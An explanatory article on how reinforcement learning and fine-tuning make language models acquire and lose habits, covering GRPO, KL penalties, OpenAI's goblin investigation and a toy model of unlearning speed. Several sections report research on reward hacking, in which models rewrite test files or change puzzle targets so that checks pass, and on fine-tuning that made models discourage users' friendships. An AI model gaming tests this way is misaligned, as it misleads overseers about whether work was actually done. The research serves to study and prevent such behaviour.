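# How reward-trained AI models acquire and unlearn behaviours under fine-tuning

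## What reward-based training does to a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. Developers then adjust it in a much shorter phase called fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. In reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to improve models' mathematics and coding and to make assistants more helpful, but it can also leave a model with unintended habits.

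*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards alone. It was rewarded for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between prescribed tags. Neither reward concerned vocabulary, yet during training the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. The company welcomed the use of "wait", which accompanied rechecking of earlier steps. To reduce language mixing in the successor model, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. The text became more readable, but performance dropped slightly.

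Anyone who has to remove such a habit, preserve one, or judge a claim that one is gone needs to know whether models learn behaviours faster than they unlearn them, and what remains inside a model after a behaviour stops appearing.

### The model as a policy

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call the model viewed this way a policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. The policy depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for one prompt can change its responses to others.

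Suppose an assistant has a pet phrase, "Let's untangle this". The behaviour rate is the share of responses to a given set of prompts that contain the phrase. If 30 out of 200 responses do, the rate is 15%. The rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts, since the phrase might open most answers to technical questions and never appear in a poem. A measured rate of zero is only an estimate, because if a model uses the phrase in 1.5% of its responses, about one in twenty samples of 200 responses won't contain it.

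### One round of training on one prompt

Many of the experiments on this subject use a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it as an alternative that needs less computation than an older method, which trained a second large model alongside the first to estimate what score to expect. GRPO gets that estimate by sampling several responses to the same prompt and averaging their scores.

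Take the prompt "Why does bread rise?" The training program samples four responses from the current model. Each sampled response is a rollout. A grader then gives each rollout a number, its reward, here on a scale from 0 to 10. Finally the program works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

A = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

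The result, A, is the advantage. In this group the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.24.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Let's untangle this", then a clear and correct explanation | 9 | +1.34 | 25% | 28.4% |
| 2. Correct but terse | 7 | +0.45 | 25% | 26.0% |
| 3. "Let's untangle this", then a half-correct explanation | 5 | −0.45 | 25% | 23.8% |
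| 4. Wrong | 3 | −1.34 | 25% | 21.8% |

The last two columns assume, for simplicity, that the model can give only these four responses, and that the update adds a tenth of each response's advantage to the logarithm of its probability, then rescales the four probabilities to total 100%. In a real model, any complete response has a tiny probability and the update changes probabilities by adjusting the weights, but it pushes each sampled response in the same direction as in the table.

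The chance of seeing the phrase has risen from 50% to 52.2% because it happened to open the best answer, even though the grader scored only the explanations. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so training reinforces the tokens of "Let's untangle this" as strongly as the tokens about yeast. Over many prompts, these chance effects cancel out if the phrase is unrelated to quality. If the phrase tends to accompany good answers, or if the grader slightly favours it, the model uses it more often. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but a token's advantage is then the sum of the scores for the steps from that point on, so an opening phrase is still reinforced when the steps after it score well.

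Advantages depend only on differences within the group. Had the grader given all four responses a 9, there would have been nothing to reinforce. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that a group in which every response succeeds, or none does, contributes no update from the reward. The training runs in that paper therefore collected responses with nonzero advantages and updated the model only once they had enough of them. The same holds for habits. If all four responses open with "Let's untangle this", or none contains it, the group offers no comparison between answers with and without the phrase, so scoring the phrase up or down cannot change how often the model uses it.

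Real runs repeat this round on a large scale. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 10,400 updates, each using 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million responses. This kind of training is called on-policy because the model learns from its own recent responses. The responses can be slightly out of date. DeepSeek-AI sampled 8,192 at a time and split them into 16 portions, one for each update, so the model had already changed fifteen times when it reached the last portion. GRPO accounts for this by tracking how much each response's probability has changed since sampling, and it stops pushing the probability further once the change passes a set limit.

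### Imitation, and the pull of a reference model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the form of fine-tuning that works by imitation. The developer collects example responses, from people or from another model, and training raises the probability of each one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side. Simplified, they are:

SFT: raise the average of log π(y|x), with y taken from a fixed set of examples

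Reinforcement learning: raise the average of A(x, y) · log π(y|x), with y sampled from the model itself

The formulas for SFT and reinforcement learning differ in where the responses come from and how each response is weighted. SFT gives every example a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning weights each response by its advantage, and when the advantage is negative, training lowers the response's probability.

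Both differences matter to someone trying to change a model's habit. A developer can use SFT to teach a model a phrase it has never used, such as "Let's untangle this", by writing a few hundred answers that open with it. A reward can strengthen the phrase only once the model has produced it. To remove the phrase, SFT works indirectly. It makes answers without the phrase more probable, which makes others less probable because probabilities add up to 100%. Reinforcement learning can make the phrase less probable directly, through negative advantages, but only while the phrase still appears in the samples.

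Commercial models usually go through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, in four stages: SFT on several thousand example conversations, reinforcement learning, SFT on a broader mixture of data, and more reinforcement learning. Users see a habit learned early in such a sequence only if it survives the later training on other material.

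Many reward-based runs add a restraint. The developer keeps a copy of the model, the reference model, and subtracts a penalty that grows as the trained policy moves away from it. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all responses y of π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree exactly, and swapping them generally gives a different number. In the bread example, the KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.005 after the single update. If training continued until the model always gave response 1, the divergence would reach 1.39.

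How strongly the penalty holds a model back depends on its coefficient and on the choice of reference. Shao and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.04, and DeepSeek-AI multiplied it by 0.001. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes keeping the starting model as the reference for the whole run, while DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference with the latest model every 400 updates. If the reference predates a habit such as saying "Let's untangle this", the penalty pulls the model back towards its old way of speaking, but if the reference was copied after the habit took hold, the penalty helps to preserve the phrase.

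### Four ways for a phrase to disappear

Suppose the assistant used to open 90% of its answers with "Let's untangle this" but now, on the same prompts, never does. Quite different events could have caused this drop in the behaviour rate, and four terms distinguish them.

Extinction is the decline of a behaviour after the reward for it stops. The assistant's grader used to give a bonus for the phrase, and the phrase died away after the developer withdrew the bonus. The term comes from Pavlov (1927), who describes in *Conditioned Reflexes* how he taught a dog to salivate at the sound of a metronome by following the sound with food. When he then sounded the metronome every two minutes without feeding the dog, it salivated less and less. He chose the name "extinction" because it implied no hypothesis about the mechanism, and the same caution makes sense for models. The parallel with animals is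 also incomplete, because under GRPO, withdrawing the bonus does not in itself make the phrase less frequent. If the phrase has no effect on the score, the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely cancel on average. Something else has to lower the rate, such as a KL penalty towards a reference model that doesn't use the phrase, or a grader that scores direct answers higher.

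Suppression lowers the rate of a behaviour but leaves its internal basis in place. For example, the developer might have deducted points for the phrase until the model stopped opening with it, while the parts of the network that produce it stayed much the same. Erasure removes the internal representations (the patterns of activity on which the phrase depends), so the model would have to learn the phrase again as if for the first time. Extinction refers to how a behaviour declines, and it can result in either suppression or erasure.

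Psychologists long argued over whether extinction erases what an animal has learned or only inhibits it. Classical theories of conditioning predicted erasure. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) calls it widely accepted that this prediction was wrong, because extinguished responses return under many conditions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) likewise concludes that extinction weakens actions animals perform for a reward without erasing the original learning. Other procedures may still cause erasure. *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2017) found signs of inhibition in rats after one session of fear extinction and signs of erasure after repeated sessions.

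A recent experiment on mice separates the two outcomes more sharply. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a preprint, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after either of two tones. One group then heard the first tone without sugar until they stopped licking in anticipation. A second group did too, but in between they also heard the other tone, which was still sometimes followed by sugar. The second group was slower to stop licking, and its licking recovered less on its own. After a further phase in which neither tone brought sugar, the two groups could not be told apart by their licking in response to the first tone. When the sugar returned, the first group resumed licking within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had originally, and 40% of its mice never resumed.

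Pavlov noticed a related effect, which he called "silent extinction beyond the zero". If he kept sounding the metronome after the saliva had stopped, the reflex took longer to recover. Similarly, if a language model has a one in ten thousand chance of producing one phrase and a one in a billion chance of producing another, both will almost certainly be missing from 200 samples, but the first is much closer to coming back.

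The fourth word, forgetting, covers unintended losses. For example, the developer trains the assistant to draft contracts, and it stops saying "Let's untangle this", although the developer wasn't trying to remove the phrase. A 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, which Robert French describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), showed how severe such losses can be in a neural network. They trained a small network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the corresponding sums with a two. Within one to five rounds of this new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and it also became known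 as catastrophic forgetting. The suspected cause was that the network stores everything it has learned in a single set of weights, which also allows it to generalise.

A network could score zero on the old material and still retain some of what it had learned. The early studies counted a sum as forgotten if any part of the network's output was too far from the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material. It often relearned very quickly, which suggests that much of the original learning had survived. Later researchers found cases in which more had been lost, and by the time of French's review most discussions of catastrophic forgetting included both measures.

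## Tracing how a behaviour was acquired

A model can acquire a behaviour from the examples it imitates, from a reward, or from later training that brings out an association it learned earlier. A developer who removes only one of these causes may see the behaviour return in the next model. OpenAI had this problem when its models began to mention goblins.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause of ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" and "gremlin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The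 increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

Mentions of the creatures became more frequent still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's personality settings. Users could choose a personality, which was set by a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a nerdy mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the cause had been a general internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly. But the skew alone did not show that training was the cause, because a prompt that asks for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins occasionally.

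The company then examined its reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how each reward had scored rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and rollouts from the same task without those words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher average scores to the outputs with creature words. Comparing outputs within a task matters because some tasks are more likely to produce creature words and some are easier to score well on. A comparison across tasks would mix these differences with the reward's tendency to favour creature words. The 76.2% figure measures how many datasets showed this tendency, not how large the score differences were.

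This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but the creatures also appeared without it, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of them during training and found that the rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. To use invented figures, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. Training would produce this pattern if it made the word more likely by the same factor under every prompt. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

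The habit also spread through SFT. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as examples for later models to imitate. Once rewarded rollouts mentioned goblins, the examples did too, and a model that imitated them produced more goblins in its own rollouts. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

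In mid-March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. This drop need not reflect a change in the model's weights, because the company had withdrawn the prompt that produced two-thirds of the mentions. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's question.

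### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

The habit did not have to spread to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train small models to mention goblins, each under a single system prompt, and then measured the habit under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the models mentioned goblins under almost every prompt. When the training prompt was instead the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed largely confined to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points above the average under the others.

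Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when nobody instructs it otherwise, and that this persona also influences its behaviour in other roles. If so, training that changes the default persona should affect behaviour in many roles, while the effects of training in an unusual role should stay within that role. To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviours and 15 prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the base model's internal activity from its default state. The greater the distance, the more the behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt (correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

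The model's earlier training also made a difference. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under persona prompts, either directly or after first training them to mention goblins with no system prompt.

| Goblin training | Rate under the persona prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
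| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% was already present after the first round of training. The persona training itself then raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 percentage points, compared with at most 0.4 points when there was no first round. A first round on a different behaviour also made the effects of later training spread more widely, though by varying amounts. Commercial models go through several rounds of training, so earlier rounds may help explain why the goblin references in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

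These experiments used imitation, but habits learned from reward can also spread to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO, using a grader that accepted a test function written by the model, so an empty test received the same reward as a correct solution. The training prompt described an expert programmer. After 200 updates, the model cheated in this way in 49.8% of its responses under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade reward hacking. Before GRPO training, the model never cheated under any of these prompts.

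### A habit planted by imitation and amplified by reward

Whereas OpenAI's investigators worked backwards from a finished product, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment in which they could introduce a habit and track its growth. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle, such as reaching 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each exactly once. One file holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and a second holds the test that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files until the test passes.

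The environment computes two scores. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, and training never uses it. A response counts as cheating when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The true reward can be computed here with a line of arithmetic, whereas judging it in most realistic coding tasks is a lot of work.

For the imitation stage, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Without being asked to cheat, o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find an answer, for instance by rewriting the test to accept anything. These cases made up about 1.2% of the kept solutions, or nearly 190.

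The researchers first gave eight models reward training without any imitation stage. Only two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then had the models that had not cheated imitate o4-mini's solutions before the same reward training. All started it with cheating rates near zero, but their curves soon diverged:

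| Model | Parameters | Cheating during reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | Takes off within 100 steps, peaks at 80–90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Rises more slowly, peaks at 80–90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Stays below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | Stays below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Stays near zero |

In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of the puzzles when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85.0% when it sampled normally. As cheating rose in the two Qwen models at the top of the table, their true reward fell, so they were abandoning solutions they could previously find. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Llama-3.1-8B never showed the same pattern. The comparison by size is also imperfect because the researchers trained all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but only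 a small set of added weights in the larger ones.

To test whether the cheating examples caused the cheating, Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the data and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and its true reward reached about 0.78. This is much stronger evidence of causation than finding the examples in the data, because the rest of the procedure was the same.

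A second experiment varied the proportion of cheating examples in a fixed total of 2,000. With 5%, 10% or 20%, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time, and a higher proportion only made it start sooner. Two other small models settled at lower rates of cheating, which were lowest when the proportion was 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, 100 cheating examples among 2,000 led to far more cheating than nearly 190 among 15,599. An investigator should therefore record both the number and the share of suspect examples.

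The form a behaviour takes can hint at how a model acquired it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, as o4-mini often had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating by itself, always changed the puzzle instead. For the puzzle above, it made 175 from the four numbers and changed the target from 57 to match. The two models also differ in size, so the 7B model's similarity to o4-mini suggests, but does not prove, that it learned this method by imitation.

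The habit carried over to other programming tasks. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems, and Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after imitation and rose to 17% after reward training. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the final rates were 10% to 14%. Another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial. The models cheated differently here, by writing the expected outputs of the visible tests into their code, so they had learned something more general than one trick. However, the HumanEval prompt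 used the same two-file format and included the same promise of a reward for passing, which may have encouraged the transfer.

### Why a behaviour that is already present grows

A behaviour's starting rate can determine whether a model learns it through training, because a reward can act only on what the model produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start, showed no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. These models differ in other ways too, but Clay and colleagues also changed the starting rate by fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on the quotation then learned it quickly, while those fine-tuned to avoid it failed to learn it. Partial credit for near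 misses can overcome a low starting rate, because the model then receives some reward before it produces the whole target.

Once a behaviour appears in the samples, its frequency affects how much the reward reinforces it. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the outcome, illustrates this with a toy model. Each possible answer i has a score θᵢ, and its probability πᵢ is proportional to exp(θᵢ). On average, one update changes the score by

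Δθᵢ = η · πᵢ · Aᵢ

where η is the step size and Aᵢ is the answer's reward minus the average reward. The factor πᵢ is there because a likelier answer turns up in more samples and so receives more pushes. If answers a and b earn the same reward, they have the same advantage A, and the update changes the logarithm of their ratio by

Δ log(πₐ / π_b) = η · A · (πₐ − π_b)

As long as A is positive, the answer that starts ahead pulls further ahead.

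Suppose a model ends an explanation with a goblin metaphor 30% of the time, another metaphor 20% of the time and no metaphor 50% of the time. The grader gives 1 for any metaphor and 0 for none. The average reward is 0.5, so both kinds of metaphor have an advantage of +0.5. With a step size of 1, one update raises goblin metaphors to about 36% and other metaphors to 23%. The lead of goblin metaphors grows from 10 points to 13, even though the grader scores both kinds equally.

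This effect requires a worse answer, whose probability can shift to the good ones. Without one, the training updates cancel on average, as they do for a phrase that no longer earns a bonus.

Chance affects real training because each update is based on small groups of samples. If a model shows a habit in 5% of its responses, about two-thirds of groups of eight responses will not contain it. An early group that happens to contain the habit can give it a lead, which later updates enlarge. Geodesic simulated repeated runs that started with two equally likely and equally rewarded answers. Some runs ended up with one answer and some with the other, and the outcomes varied less with larger groups and smaller steps. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same outcome under GRPO in a small test environment with three equally correct answers. One answer came to dominate even when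 all three started out equally likely, while the total share of correct answers stayed high. *Rewarding the Unlikely* reports that GRPO is less likely to reinforce rare correct solutions than common ones, although making several updates from each batch of samples made the rare ones more likely too.

A strategy that earns less reward can also dominate for a while if it starts out more common. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and cheating always earns the reward. If cheating starts out rare, the model first learns to make honest attempts, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Countdown-Code looks similar, with the initial cheating coming from the imitated examples. However, Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

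A habit can also become more frequent because it suits the training problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) examined models that could reason in more than one style and varied the mix of problems between 50–50 and 90–10. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses in one style closely matched the share of problems that style suited. The models had learned which style to use for which problem. In such cases, an investigator should look at the choice of prompts, because the grader may not score one style higher than another.

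### One trained behaviour can bring in another

Fine-tuning can bring out an unwanted behaviour that it neither rewarded nor demonstrated. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such cases in *Behavioral Couplings*. They wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, an invented character who explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the next word, as in pretraining. Afterwards the model showed neither behaviour. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that used the rubber-duck style but did not discourage friendships, and it began urging users to let their friendships lapse. A model that received the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents did not do this.

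Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, and Quanquer studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Across all three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to questions designed to elicit it. It rarely appeared when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on a similar but different behaviour. For instance, after training on an interest in chemistry, the model expressed a wish to conquer humanity in 10% of responses. Some of this selectivity may come from the documents, since the instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

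Two behaviours can also be linked through a third. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky, so reading the documents one at a time would not have revealed the link. But after training on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its responses to the relevant questions.

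All of these experiments used SFT, so they don't show that a reward would bring out a coupled behaviour equally well. But they suggest a possible reason why a playful style came with goblins in the first place, which OpenAI's account doesn't explain. The model may have learned from its pretraining text that nerdy, playful people talk about such creatures.

### Four checks for finding the source

The easiest check is to search the training data, including SFT examples, preference data and any outputs recycled from earlier models. A search can show whether the data contained examples of the behaviour for the model to imitate, and how often. Rare examples are easy to miss by eye. Someone who read 50 random examples from the Countdown-Code data would probably have seen no cheating. Finding the behaviour does not prove that the data caused it, because an earlier model with the same habit may have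 written the examples. A search that finds nothing does not rule the data out either, because keywords miss variants, as OpenAI's growing list of creatures illustrates, and a coupling can be spread across documents that look harmless separately.

The next check compares scored rollouts. For each prompt and each reward, the investigator subtracts the average score of the rollouts without the behaviour from the average score of those with it. A consistent difference shows that a reward favours responses containing the behaviour, but not necessarily because of the behaviour itself, since answers that mention goblins may also be livelier in other ways. Rescoring the same answers with the goblins edited out would help to separate the two explanations. The investigator should also compare the combined score, because another reward may cancel the preference. The check works only while the samples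 contain both kinds of response, so rollouts saved from early in training are best. Finding no difference doesn't rule out the training run as the cause, because a behaviour that starts out more common than its alternatives can become more common still even when the reward doesn't favour it.

To establish what caused a behaviour, the developer has to retrain the model from the same earlier checkpoint (a saved copy), leaving out one reward or one set of examples at a time. Khalifa and colleagues did this when they removed the cheating examples. OpenAI's published account includes no comparable run without the Nerdy reward. The company removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so the effect of its fix cannot show how much the reward and the data each contributed. Each version needs several runs, because identical set-ups can produce different results by chance. If the model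 already has the habit at the chosen checkpoint, removing the reward tests only whether the reward sustains it. If either of two rewards is enough to produce the habit, removing just one will appear to make no difference, so the developer also needs a run without both.

The last check measures the behaviour outside the rewarded condition, under other system prompts and on other tasks, and compares the results with those of a checkpoint from before the training. An increase means the habit has spread. Measurements taken throughout a single run, like OpenAI's, can show that it spread during reward training, before any recycled examples could have contributed. Finding no increase is weaker evidence, because detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% takes tens of thousands of responses, and a coupled behaviour may not appear until something triggers the behaviour it is coupled with. A system prompt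 can be enough. Hahm and colleagues took the model trained on their documents and, without further training, instructed it to show the first behaviour. The second then appeared in 45% to 56% of responses.

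## Estimating how fast reward raises or lowers a behaviour

A developer who has found the reward behind a habit can try to remove the habit by reversing that reward. The number of updates this takes depends on the model, the learning rate and the grader, and no formula predicts it. But a simplified model with only two possible responses shows what affects the speed, and why a habit learned in a hundred updates might take two thousand to remove. The simplified model's figures are only illustrative. Experiments on language models support its main prediction, that reward training stalls when nearly all responses to a prompt earn the same reward. The evidence for its other predictions is weaker.

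### Two responses and a reward gap

Suppose an assistant can open its answer to a prompt with "Let's untangle this" or answer directly. Let p be the probability of the phrase, which is also its behaviour rate on this prompt. Let Δ be the reward for using the phrase minus the reward for answering directly. It is easier to follow the log-odds than p itself:

z = log[p / (1 − p)]

The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, 2.94 at 95% and 6.91 at 99.9%.

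As in Geodesic's toy model, an average update changes each response's score by the step size η times its probability times its advantage. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, start from the same rule. With two responses, the phrase has an advantage of (1 − p)Δ and the direct answer an advantage of −pΔ. The phrase's score therefore rises by ηp(1 − p)Δ, and the score of the direct answer falls by the same amount. The log-odds are the difference between the two scores, so they change by twice as much. Absorbing the 2 into η gives

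dz/dt = η p(1 − p) Δ

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely, 0.0475 when one of them has a probability of 95%, and about 0.001 when that probability is 99.9%. Training slows down at the extremes because it works by comparing the two responses, and one of them is rare.

If the developer now penalises the phrase as heavily as the old reward favoured it, only the sign of Δ changes. At every value of p, the log-odds move as fast as before but in the opposite direction, so the habit weakens as fast as it grew. If a real model unlearns a habit more slowly than it learned it, the cause must be something else, perhaps a more extreme starting point, the sampling, or internal representations that change more slowly than the responses.

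The starting point alone can make a large difference. Since 1/[p(1 − p)] equals 2 + e^z + e^(−z), the time needed to move from one rate to another is

time = [F(z at the end) − F(z at the start)] / (ηΔ), where F(z) = 2z + e^z − e^(−z)

F is −24.8 at 5%, 24.8 at 95% and 1,012.8 at 99.9%. With ηΔ = 1, the phrase takes about 50 time units to rise from 5% to 95%, and about 990 more to reach 99.9%. With the reward reversed, it takes about 1,040 to fall from 99.9% back to 5%. A habit that looks fully learned at 95% therefore takes about twenty times as long to reduce to 5% if training continues to 99.9%.

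An ordinary evaluation may not distinguish a habit that appears in 99.9% of responses from one that appears in 99.99%, although the second takes about 10,040 time units to remove, almost ten times as long as the first. When the habit appears in 95% of responses, a sample of 200 contains about ten direct answers. At 99.9%, four out of five such samples contain none, and at 99.99% nearly all contain none.

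Progress would also be hard to see during most of the removal. Starting from 99.9%, the rate is still 99.8% halfway through the 1,040 time units, and the drop from 95% to 5% happens within the last 50. Someone who tried the penalty for 500 units might conclude that it did not work. A behaviour's rate can also rise slowly at first and then quickly, which may be why Qwen2-7B took so long to start producing its film quotation.

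The last few per cent are slow as well. Reducing the phrase's probability from 5% to 0.1% takes another 990 time units. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that, under a stated assumption, each GRPO step cuts the probability of forbidden words by at least a fixed percentage, so the probability shrinks exponentially, though it never reaches zero. In the two-response model, the percentage cut has no fixed minimum, because one time unit of penalty removes a share of p equal to roughly p(1 − p)². That share is about 12% when p is 50%, 1% when p is 1%, and one part in a million when p is 99.9%. A developer would have to check that the paper's assumption holds at the rates in question before relying on the exponential result.

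### Standard deviations and small groups

Near saturation, the rewards in a group hardly vary, so GRPO's division by their standard deviation enlarges the few differences that remain. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculates this effect for a grader that gives only 0 or 1. If a share s of responses succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and each failure has an advantage of −√(s/(1 − s)). If the grader now gives 1 to direct answers and 0 to the phrase, which the assistant uses 99.9% of the time, a direct answer has an advantage of 31.6.

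In the two-response model, the speed becomes

dz/dt = η √(p(1 − p))

when the grader favours the phrase, and the negative of this when it favours direct answers. The trip from 5% to 95% now takes about 17 time units, and the return from 99.9% takes about 71. Removal takes about four times as long as learning, instead of twenty-one. The size of the reward gap has also dropped out. Doubling a penalty makes no difference if the phrase is the only thing that affects the score, because the standard deviation doubles too. A larger penalty helps only when other differences between the answers also contribute to the standard deviation.

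These figures assume groups large enough to contain both responses in their true proportions. A group of eight contains both about 34% of the time when the phrase is at 5% (or at 95%), but only 0.8% of the time when it is at 99.9%. A uniform group teaches the model nothing about the phrase. When a lone direct answer does turn up among seven answers with the phrase, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, far below the 31.6 in Mroueh's formula. Small groups therefore cancel most of what the division gained:

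| Kind of training | 5% to 95% | 99.9% back to 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, no division by the standard deviation | 50 | 1,040 | 21 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 17 | 71 | 4.3 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 22 | 400 | 18 |
| SFT on examples with, then without, the phrase | 25 | 29 | 1.2 |

The time units differ from row to row, so only the ratios are comparable. The first row corresponds to RLOO, which, as Geodesic notes, is GRPO without the division and with a single update per batch. In the last row, the developer supplies the direct answers, so it doesn't matter that the model almost never produces them. Imitating a direct answer lowers z at the rate ηp, which is close to its maximum when the habit is saturated.

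The ratios give a rough forecast of how many updates it takes to remove a behaviour, assuming the same learning rate and prompts in both directions. If the phrase took 100 updates to rise from 5% to 95%, and training then continued until it reached 99.9%, bringing it back to 5% would take about 2,100, 430 and 1,800 updates by the ratios in the first three rows, and about 120 with SFT.

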